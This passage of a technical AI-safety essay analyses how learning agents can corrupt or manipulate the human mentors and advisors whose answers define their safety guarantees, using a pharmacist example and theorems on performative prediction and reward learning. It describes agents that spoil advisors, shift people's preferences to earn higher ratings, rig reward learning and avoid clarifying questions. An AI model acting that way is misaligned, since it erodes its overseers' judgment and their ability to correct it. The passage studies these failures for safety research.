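Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent observes the whole state, which they call a standard but limiting assumption. If the mentor is part of the environment, the agent must therefore be able to see how alert its pharmacist is. It needs to know how much today's pharmacist differs in alertness from the pharmacist who gave each stored answer, though it doesn't need a full description of alertness.

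*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) models a person's preferences and beliefs as part of the state and concludes that a system can only infer them from behavior, feedback and language. It also reviews evidence that asking people about their preferences helps to form those preferences. Questions could affect alertness too, so asking the pharmacist every day how carefully they are checking might change how carefully they check.

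With even a small, constant measurement error, the theorem's bound on the total shortfall no longer goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues don't consider such errors, but the effect follows from their proof. If each reading of the state can be off by δ, two states that seem ε apart may be ε + 2δ apart, and a mistake in a familiar state can add *L*(ε + 2δ) to the shortfall instead of *L*ε. If the state consists of *n* numbers, the number of mistakes in *T* steps is of order *T*^(1/(2*n*+2)), so the extra shortfall grows with the length of the run. With *n* = 5, a million steps, *L* = 1 and δ = 0.01, it is only about 0.06, ignoring constants and logarithms. Misreadings can also make the mentor's answers look inconsistent, which would increase the number of mistakes.

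Another option is to give the agent a record of the recent events that led to the mentor's condition. This avoids measuring the condition, but it adds many more variables to the state.

### Each extra number slows the agent down

The agent has to collect answers throughout the space of possible states. If it divides the range of each number describing the state into ten parts, three numbers give 1,000 combinations and five give 100,000. A program that has learned how to handle a chart when the pharmacist is alert has to learn it again for a pharmacist who is tired, trusting, or both.

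The table applies the theorem's rates to a run of a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last row is for the case where a designer supplies the previous ten charts in place of the mentor's condition.

| What the state contains | Numbers (*n*) | Exponent for queries | Queries | Total safety shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chart | 3 | 7/8 | 178,000 | 0.18 |
| A chart and the mentor's alertness | 4 | 9/10 | 251,000 | 0.25 |
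| A chart, alertness and trust | 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 0.32 |
| A chart and the ten before it | 33 | 67/68 | 816,000 | 0.82 |

Going from three numbers to five raises the share of steps with a query from 18 to 32 per cent. Bringing it back to 18 per cent would require a run a thousand times longer.

### Similar conditions must have similar consequences

Local generalization now has to hold for the mentor's condition as well as the patient's. In the reward theorem, this means reusing an answer from a similar state must barely change the probabilities of the next states, which include the mentor's next condition.

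A tipping point violates this assumption. Suppose the mentor is a pharmacist whose temptation to cut corners is a number between 0 and 1. The pharmacist acts carefully below 0.5 and takes a shortcut above it. If anyone takes the shortcut, the temptation jumps to 1 permanently. At 0.499 the pharmacist would act carefully and remain careful, while at 0.501 the pharmacist would take the shortcut. Applying the answer from 0.501 at 0.499 makes the pharmacist permanently careless, although the two states are only 0.002 apart. The assumption therefore requires *L* to be at least 500, and the required *L* grows without limit as the states get closer to the threshold. Since the theorem's bounds are proportional to *L*, they become useless.

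The two-valued version of the example avoids this problem because its conditions are a full unit apart, so *L* = 1 is enough. Describing the two sides of a tipping point as far apart, as Plaut and colleagues suggest for the X-ray spots, would have the same effect. But to do that for a pharmacist, a designer must know where the tipping point is, and the obvious way to find out is to push the pharmacist past it.

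The assumption can fail without a tipping point. It requires that wherever a mentor's rule switches between two actions along a continuous scale, both actions have the same consequences at the switch. If a pharmacist halves the dose when kidney function falls below 60, it is plausible that at 60 the full and half doses suit the patient about equally well. Once the mentor is treated as part of the environment, the two doses must also have the same effect on the pharmacist. If half doses prompt the pharmacist to look at the chart again and full doses don't, the assumption fails even though both doses are fine for the patient.

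Even a better proof would need some assumption of this kind. Plaut and colleagues showed this with the mentor whose rule changes only within a short, unknown interval and whom the agent must never contradict. The interval could be a range of fatigue in which the pharmacist has to rest. Suppose it covers 1/100,000 of the scale, fatigue varies at random, and the agent asks 10,000 times in a million steps. Fatigue will fall inside the interval about ten times, but the agent has at most about a 1 in 10 chance of ever asking when it does. The agent's chance of a fatal mistake is therefore about 90 per cent.

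### Kosoy's advisor must stay sane in every condition

Tipping points aren't a problem for Kosoy's theorem, because it assumes a finite number of states and doesn't measure the distance between them. The repair also lets the true hypothesis include a habit such as the pharmacist's growing use of drug *b*.

But the agent needs a hypothesis for each way the advisor might react. If ten hypotheses about the world and the advisor each combine with ten possible reactions, the agent needs 100 hypotheses. Kosoy doesn't make this calculation, but with the same values as before (ε = 0.1, two actions and *t* = 1), the number of steps before the bound becomes informative rises from 55 million to about 110 trillion.

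The requirement that the advisor be sane is harder to meet. Kosoy's definition applies to every state, and the states now include every condition the agent could put the advisor in. The requirement therefore assumes away most of the problem, because even an exhausted, flattered or deceived pharmacist must never do lasting harm and must choose a best action with probability greater than ε.

The theorem can still cover an advisor who has become lazy but not dangerous. In the careful/shortcut example, the careless mentor isn't sane because they never choose the best action. If they still took the careful action once in 20 steps, they would be sane for any ε below 0.05. The agent could then learn the careful action from those examples, since Kosoy compares the agent with the optimal policy rather than with the mentor.

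However, nothing in the repaired theorem discourages the agent from spoiling its advisor. Kosoy's test for a trap depends on how much reward the best policy could still get, and the best policy needs no advice. Losing a good advisor therefore doesn't count as lost value, and the agent's safety depends entirely on whether the advisor is still sane after being spoiled.

Kosoy's 2017 post offers an alternative that uses corrupt states. The advisor need not stay sane once corrupt, but the advisor's ordinary work must never lead to corruption. MIRI adds that the same protection from traps covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself. A pharmacist who gradually becomes unsafe through routine approvals meets neither requirement.

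### Agents that use the whole history gain little

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent already includes this repair. Its world-models and mentor-models can use the entire history, and the history determines the condition of any mentor who reacts only to recorded events. Adding that condition to the state therefore gives the agent no new information.

Displaying the mentor's condition would help only if the mentor reacts to something outside the record, such as who was in charge the day before. It would then serve the same purpose as recording who chose each action.

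But the lowered standard remains. The comparison still starts from the agent's current history, so after one shortcut the agent is compared with a careless mentor, whether or not the state records carelessness. Plaut and colleagues' theorem counts the damage because it uses a separate run for comparison. The larger state only extends the proof to a mentor who changes.

### Whose judgment counts once the person has changed?

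The calculations so far assume a fixed measure of success, such as patients' health. If the mentor also rates the agent's work, a change in the mentor changes the measure. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the general case, in which an AI system can alter a person's preferences.

They use the same construction. The outside world *s* and the person's "cognitive state" θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, change together under a rule T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*). But each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good in one cognitive state and bad in another.

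In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, Bob rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he believes the theories, he rates seeing more of them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over ten steps, showing him the theories every time scores 800 if each step is counted by his rating at that moment, whereas leaving him alone scores 100. By his original ratings, showing him the theories every time scores −1,000.

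Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can reward unwanted influence or is often too cautious to be useful. They define influence as any change in how the person's judgment develops compared with what would happen if the system did nothing.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Influence it can reward |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Making the person easier to please |
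| Final reward | The person at the end | Anything that leaves the person approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Stopping the person from changing their mind |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Whatever that person would have wanted, even if it changes them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how their judgment develops | None, though often only inaction qualifies |
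| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring later steps | Quick gains, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designers choose | Whatever that version would want, even if it changes the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Only influence that leaves no version worse off than inaction would |

The initial-reward objective ignores every later change in a person's preferences, but it can still push them away from their initial ones. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial wish leads him to regret it.

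Putting θ in the state doesn't settle which objective to use. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision problem with a single fixed reward function can express any objective once someone has chosen it, if necessary by including the whole history in the state. But the mathematics may not determine which objective to choose. In another of their examples, a digital trainer can nudge a tired woman to exercise, which she dislikes until she has started. The numbers in this example are exactly the same as in Bob's, so anyone who approves of the nudge but objects to converting Bob must rely on information that isn't in the formal model.

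In the careful/shortcut example, suppose the mentor rates the careful action 0.9 whether careful or careless, but rates the shortcut 0.5 when careful and 1 when careless. If each step counts at the mentor's rating at the time, always taking the shortcut earns a higher total rating than always taking the careful action in any run of six or more steps. If the final mentor's ratings count, it earns more in a run of any length, and if the original mentor's count, it never does. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the first case, called real-time reward, for a single one-way change in the person. If causing the change allows a higher average rating than any policy that avoids it, then every optimal policy causes the change in a long enough run.

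This is a serious problem for Kosoy's theorem, which compares the agent with the optimal policy. If the reward is the advisor's current ratings, the optimal policy is to spoil the advisor. An agent that keeps the advisor careful then has a regret of about 0.1 per step, so the agent would have to manipulate the advisor to achieve low regret.

The agent in Plaut and colleagues' reward theorem avoids this because it never sees rewards. Its regret bound holds for every fixed function of state and action at once, so with the repair the agent does nearly as well as the mentor acting alone, by both the careful mentor's ratings and the careless one's. This is close to the main condition in ParetoUD, with the mentor's separate run in place of inaction, though neither paper draws the connection. This version also gives the agent something useful to do, whereas inaction is often the only policy that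 satisfies ParetoUD.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that ParetoUD is too cautious for many settings, and Kanwal and Tran start their reply from this concession. Their claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is slightly too strong. Inaction does meet the condition that no version of the person ends up worse off than under inaction, but ParetoUD also rules it out if some other policy would benefit one version and harm none.

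Kanwal and Tran regard influence as normal and unavoidable, and would limit it, not eliminate it. In their proposal, a system maximizes its estimate of the person's well-being subject to several constraints, each with a tolerance that someone has to set. They also distinguish the system's actions from the way it presents information and asks for input, which designers control. For an agent with a mentor, the second category would include the wording and timing of its questions.

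Kanwal and Tran's proposal is a sketch, with no theorem or experiment to show that a system could meet its constraints. One constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with the whole course of events when looking back at the end. It has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, since a pharmacist who has come to prefer shortcuts would look back on the change with approval. The proposal therefore needs a separate limit on manipulation.

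## What limits on the agent's influence would restore the guarantees?

Kanwal and Tran would limit an AI system's influence on people, but they don't work out how much influence the system can have before a safety theorem fails. A limit restores the *proof* if the theorem's steps are valid again, and the *benchmark* if the theorem again compares the agent with a mentor whom the agent hasn't made worse. Some limits restore only one of the two.

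### A mentor who changes rarely and says so

Suppose a pharmacist follows one rule until a new guideline arrives, then switches to another. If the program learns of the change immediately, it can delete its stored answers and restart. The proof by Plaut and colleagues then applies separately to each period between changes. The new rule may even depend on what the program did earlier, because that rule is already fixed when the program restarts.

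Plaut and colleagues don't discuss restarts, but their bounds give the cost. If *n* numbers describe each state, the total safety shortfall over a stretch of *m* steps is of order *m*^(−1/(2*n*+2)), ignoring logarithms. Suppose the changes divide a run of *T* steps into *c* equal stretches. The total shortfall is then of order

*c* · (*T*/*c*)^(−1/(2*n*+2)) = *c*^((2*n*+3)/(2*n*+2)) · *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)).

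This bound goes to zero if the number of changes grows more slowly than *T*^(1/(2*n*+3)). With *n* = 1 and a million steps, that threshold is about 16 changes, but the bound is already about 1 there and guarantees nothing. It is about 0.03 for a mentor who never changes and about 0.18 with four stretches. The number of queries increases more slowly, from about 32,000 with no changes to 63,000 with 16 stretches.

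This calculation tunes the algorithm to the length of each stretch, which requires knowing in advance when the next change will come. Very short stretches also add a lot to the shortfall. Tuning the algorithm to the whole run avoids both problems. The number of mistakes in any stretch, however short, is then at most of order *T*^(1/(2*n*+2)), and each mistake adds at most *L* · *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)) to the shortfall. The total shortfall is of order *c* · *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)), so the number of changes only has to grow more slowly than *T*^(1/(2*n*+2)). For *n* = 1 and a million steps, this raises the threshold to about 32. With ten numbers per patient, though, the bound is above 1 after a single change.

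Kosoy's agent could also restart after every change, but each time it would risk discarding the true hypothesis. That risk was up to 9 per cent in the earlier example.

The announcement has to be prompt. Suppose the old dose has become dangerous and adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe each time it is given, and the program hears about the change 100 steps late. That delay alone can create about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and this risk does not shrink as runs get longer. Prompt announcement is harder for complacency, which has no definite start date, than for a new guideline or a new pharmacist.

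Promptly announcing a change in the mentor's rule restores the proof but doesn't ensure that the agent is safe, because the theorem compares the agent with whatever rule the mentor follows at the time. If the mentor in the careful/shortcut example announces a switch to the shortcut, the agent deletes the careful answers that would have protected it and learns the shortcut. Someone other than the mentor therefore has to judge whether the change is an improvement before the program restarts.

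### Influence that fades

Suppose the agent does something the original mentor would not have done. This lowers the value of the mentor's behavior by at most δ at the next step, and the effect then shrinks by a factor ρ at each step. The total cost is at most

δ + δρ + δρ² + … = δ/(1 − ρ).

In the careful/shortcut example, a shortcut's effect never shrinks, so ρ is 1 and the loss has no limit. If the effect shrank by 1 per cent per step, a single shortcut would cause a total loss of at most 0.4/0.01 = 40, however long the run.

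This sum covers a single departure, but copying a weakened mentor can cause more. When the agent follows a slightly careless answer, it again does something the original mentor would not have done, which may renew the mentor's carelessness. If following an answer that is worse by *x* lowers the mentor's value by a further κ*x* at the next step, the decline is multiplied by ρ + κ at each step instead of ρ, and the total loss is δ/(1 − ρ − κ). With ρ = 0.9 and κ = 0.05, the loss doubles from 10δ to 20δ. With κ = 0.1, the mentor never recovers, which is how a mentor who remembers only one step can repeat a shortcut forever.

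The proof by Plaut and colleagues doesn't cover a fading influence as it stands, mainly because its mistake bound assumes that one rule fits all the mentor's answers. If mistakes alter the mentor's answers and the altered answers lead to more mistakes, the cycle could continue.

A short calculation shows when they don't. Suppose the agent considers a finite number *N* of possible rules, including the mentor's original one, and each departure from the original rule alters *r* of the mentor's later answers on average. Let *D* be the number of times the default learner's proposal differs from the mentor's answer, and *B* the number of altered answers. The agent always takes either the learner's proposal or the mentor's action, so it departs from the original rule at most *D* + *B* times. This gives, on average,

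*B* ≤ *r* · (*D* + *B*) and *D* ≤ 1.58 · (*B* + *M*).

The second inequality is the earlier bound for a mentor who sometimes breaks a fixed rule, with *M* = (*T*/*k*) · ln *N* for about *k* random checks. The two inequalities keep both *D* and *B* within a constant multiple of *M* if *r* is below about 0.39. At *r* = 0.1 the bound on mistakes is about a fifth higher than for a fixed mentor, and at *r* = 0.3 it is about three times as high. For example, *r* is 0.3 if a departure gives the next answer a 3 per cent chance of changing and this chance shrinks by a tenth at each step. Above 0.39 the argument gives no limit.

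The argument about stored answers also needs a new proof. The pharmacist's carelessness may fade within a week, but the program keeps any answer it stored in that time for the rest of the run. One bad answer can make the program treat a dangerous dose as familiar. The program could wait to store an answer until the pharmacist confirms it later, but this would require extra queries. The argument about the number of queries needs little change.

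The last gap is in comparing the agent's run with the mentor's. Fading influence limits how far the mentor's decline can push the two runs apart, but the limit is proportional to the number of departures, which grows with the length of the run. The lost reward is still sublinear if the world has no traps, but with traps, even a brief lapse can do permanent harm. Suppose each departure adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a fatal dose at the next step, and this extra risk shrinks by a tenth per step, for a total of about 10 percentage points. After 32 departures, roughly the number of mistakes in a million steps when *n* is 1, the chance of a fatal dose is about 97 per cent.

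Restoring the safety guarantee would also require the effect of each departure to shrink as runs get longer. This might be true if nearly correct doses have almost no effect on the pharmacist, but it is false if a small departure on a routine prescription can break the habit of checking.

### Feedback weak enough to settle down

An influenced mentor might stop changing without ever returning to normal. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studied a similar problem, in which predictions alter the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond to such shifts by retraining the model on the new data, which shifts the data again.

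A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues assume that moving the model's parameters by some distance moves the data by at most *q* times that distance. They also assume that the loss function curves upwards at a rate of at least *g*, and that its slope changes at a rate of at most *b*. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most *qb*/*g*, so retraining converges to a single stable model if *q* is less than *g*/*b*.

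Without such a condition, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so the retrained prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A pharmacist could cause the same cycle by prescribing low doses whenever the program favors high ones, and vice versa.

If feedback is weak, the mentor and the agent settle into a fixed relationship, and a theorem about fixed mentors could apply from then on. But that relationship may be a bad one. Suppose a pharmacist working alone would give 10 mg of a drug. When a program recommends θ mg, the pharmacist moves nine-tenths of the way from 10 to θ, then adds 1 mg, trusting the program to catch any problems. The pharmacist's dose is therefore 2 + 0.9θ. A program that starts at 10 mg and retrains each month on the pharmacist's doses will recommend 11 mg, then 11.9 mg, and eventually settle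 at 20 mg, twice the dose the pharmacist would give alone. With squared error as the loss, *b*/*g* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so this feedback counts as weak.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under similar assumptions, stable models are close to optimal ones. But an optimal model is only the one with the lowest loss on the data it produces, and here the loss is the program's disagreement with the pharmacist. The two agree completely at 20 mg, so 20 mg is optimal as well as stable. Stable models can do badly even by this measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where *q* is between half the threshold and the threshold, and methods for finding stable models converge to the model with the *highest* loss on its own data.

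The theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. This assumption is false if a pharmacist stays careless after the program returns to its original recommendations.

### Stable policies in reinforcement learning

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to agents whose policy changes both the rewards and the way the world responds to actions. Their learner repeatedly finds the best policy for the current environment, minus a penalty that favors spreading visits evenly over states and actions. They prove that this converges if the weight of the penalty is more than

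12 · *S*^(3/2) · (2*q*ᵣ + 5*S* · *q*ₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where *S* is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and *q*ᵣ and *q*ₚ measure how sensitive the rewards and the transitions are to the policy. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, the weight has to be about two million. If each reward is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a learner with this penalty would practically ignore reward. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and a much smaller penalty might work in practice.

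Mandal and colleagues also give an example of a stable policy that isn't the best one. In its single state, the agent takes action *a* with probability θ and action *b* otherwise. Action *a* earns ½ − *q*θ and *b* earns ½ + *q*θ. Always taking *b* is stable and earns ½, but taking *a* with probability ¼ earns ½ + *q*/8 on average. Action *a* could be giving a pharmacist a practice case, which maintains the pharmacist's skills and so improves the results on ordinary doses. An agent that never gives the pharmacist any practice has no evidence that practice would help, because both actions earn the same at θ = 0.

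*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result to environments with linear structure and bounds the distance between stable and optimal policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about finding the optimal policy directly, though guarantees of reaching it need their own regularity conditions.

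*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops the requirement of weak feedback. It lets the learner choose at random among the models it produced during training, and proves that if the learning algorithm has low ordinary regret, this mixture is stable however people respond to the predictions. This holds because ordinary regret bounds apply even against an adversary who sees the learner's current model before choosing the loss, and a population that reacts to the model is a special case of such an adversary. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest batch brings the predictions close to ½, which is also the optimum.

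Farina and Perdomo extend the result to data that depend on the entire history of deployed models. Earlier work on this case assumed that each model's influence on the data fades geometrically, but their result holds even if that influence lasts forever.

This result offers less than it seems to when the agent can permanently change its mentor, because stability here means only that no single model would have done better *on the data that the deployed models produced*. This is regret along the agent's own path, measured against the best fixed model instead of the mentor. An agent that takes one shortcut, leads its mentor to take shortcuts too, and then learns to predict them perfectly is stable in this sense.

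In reinforcement learning, even this modest goal is only partly achievable. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) distinguishes two versions of it. Local stability weights each possible improvement by how often the deployed policy visits the relevant state, while global stability uses the alternative policy's visits. An algorithm can achieve local stability however the environment responds, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√*T*. But local stability may overlook a better policy that relies on states the agent seldom reaches. Mandal constructs a chain of states, leading either to permanent reward or to none, where local stability is possible but no mixture of policies comes close to global stability.

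A limit ε on how much the transition probabilities can vary between policies helps somewhat. Mandal's algorithm then reduces the global gap to the order of γε/(1 − γ)³, and no algorithm that learns only from its own trajectories can reduce it below the order of γε/(1 − γ). Ignoring constants, these bounds are about 990 and 0.1 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001. An agent can earn a reward of at most 100, so the upper bound guarantees nothing even when the influence is this small.

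None of these results guarantees safety on the way to a stable outcome. In the dosing example, the program needs 44 rounds of retraining to get within 0.1 mg of its final recommendation, and patients receive the intermediate doses.

### A mentor the agent can't reach

The most direct way to prevent influence is to collect the mentor's answers before the agent starts. A hospital could record how a pharmacist handles a large set of charts, or train a model on those answers and then freeze it. Nothing the agent does later can change the recorded answers or the frozen model, so the mentor's answers depend only on the state. The benchmark is then how the pharmacist handled charts before working with the agent.

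The hospital needs a large record, with about *T*^(*n*/(*n*+1)) answers, ignoring constants, for every state to have a recorded answer as close as the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues requires. Here *T* is the number of steps and *n* is how many numbers describe each patient. For a million steps, that is 1,000 answers with one number per patient, 32,000 with three and 285,000 with ten. The program's own behavior can also produce situations nobody recorded. The program must then ask a live pharmacist or rely on the frozen model's guess, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues' proof about learned models gives little reason to trust that guess.

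A hospital could instead put each question to pharmacists who have never worked with the program and don't know whether it chose the earlier doses. Their ordinary work would maintain their skills, and unlike a recording, they could learn about new drugs. But with *n* = 1, the program asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps. If each pharmacist can answer 100 before contact with the program starts to affect their judgment, the hospital needs about 320 pharmacists.

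These pharmacists would also have to agree with one another. If their answers differ from a common rule on 1 per cent of charts, there are 10,000 departures in a million steps, and the proof allows only about 1,000 when *n* is 1. Taking the majority answer of a panel would reduce the disagreement, but several pharmacists would have to review each chart.

### When the mentor also defines success

Keeping the mentor out of reach is harder if the agent is also learning from the mentor what it should achieve. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define when such learning is *uninfluenceable*. Let *R* be a possible reward function, *h* the history and μ a possible environment. Learning is uninfluenceable if there are fixed probabilities P(*R* | μ) such that, for every complete history,

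P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) · P(μ | *h*),

where the sum is over all possible environments. In other words, the environment settles which reward function is right, and the agent's actions can only reveal which environment it is in.

Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker, which would earn 10 points, or a doctor, which would earn 1. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals a fact. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing which parent to ask. They call this kind of learning *riggable*. It can make the agent act against every goal it might have. Even if asking the mother took away 1 point in either career, the child would still ask her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

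Requiring that the agent can't change the *expected* reward function isn't enough. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the expectation is the same. But the program will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

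Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If designers tell an agent to maximize the reward function that someone *will* write down and put in an envelope in an hour, the agent can write its own. The designers could instead specify the reward function that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put a message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what the person would have written.

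A test of the idea used a small grid where an agent could collect money, collect a stethoscope or ask a parent. The mother's answer defined the correct goal. In one version, both parents were certain to say "doctor". The ordinary agent gave equal weight to both careers until it asked, so it avoided asking and went straight for the money, scoring −0.1 by the correct standard. The agent with the counterfactual goal went straight for the stethoscope and scored 0.9. An agent that learns its goal from a pharmacist could have the same motive to avoid questions whose answers would make its task harder.

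This limit prevents the mentor from correcting the agent's goal while it learns. Armstrong and colleagues say a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. The counterfactual is also harder to define in a hospital than in a grid, because nobody can observe what the pharmacist would have said if the program had never run.

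Recorded answers have the same drawback, because a pharmacist who learns from a near miss can't pass the lesson on. A compromise is to make new recordings on announced dates, using pharmacists who haven't worked with the program, and to restart the program each time. The benchmark can then improve without the program having shaped it. With *n* = 1, a million steps and three updates, the bound on the total shortfall is about 0.13, leaving out constants and logarithms. But this works only while there are pharmacists who haven't worked with the program, and if every ward uses it, new pharmacists will train alongside it.

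| Condition | Theorem | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Few, announced changes | Plaut and colleagues, avoiding catastrophe | The proof only, since the benchmark is the current mentor, however bad |
| Fading influence, no traps | Plaut and colleagues, earning reward | Potentially both, once someone has proved the mistake bound and the other missing steps |
| Fading influence, with traps | Plaut and colleagues, both theorems | Potentially both, but only if each departure's effect also shrinks as runs get longer |
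| Weak feedback | Any theorem with a mentor fixed by state, once the mentor has settled | The proof only, since the mentor may settle on bad answers |
| Recorded or frozen answers | Plaut and colleagues, both theorems | Both, where the record covers the states the agent reaches |
| Recorded or frozen answers | Cohen and Hutter, performance | Part of the benchmark: the mentor can't get worse, but earlier damage to the world still doesn't count |
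| Advisers with no exposure to the agent | Plaut and colleagues, both theorems | Both, if the advisers almost always agree |
| Uninfluenceable learning of the goal | Kosoy, when the advisor also defines the reward | The benchmark only: the optimal policy no longer gains by changing the advisor's ratings, but the advisor must still be sane |
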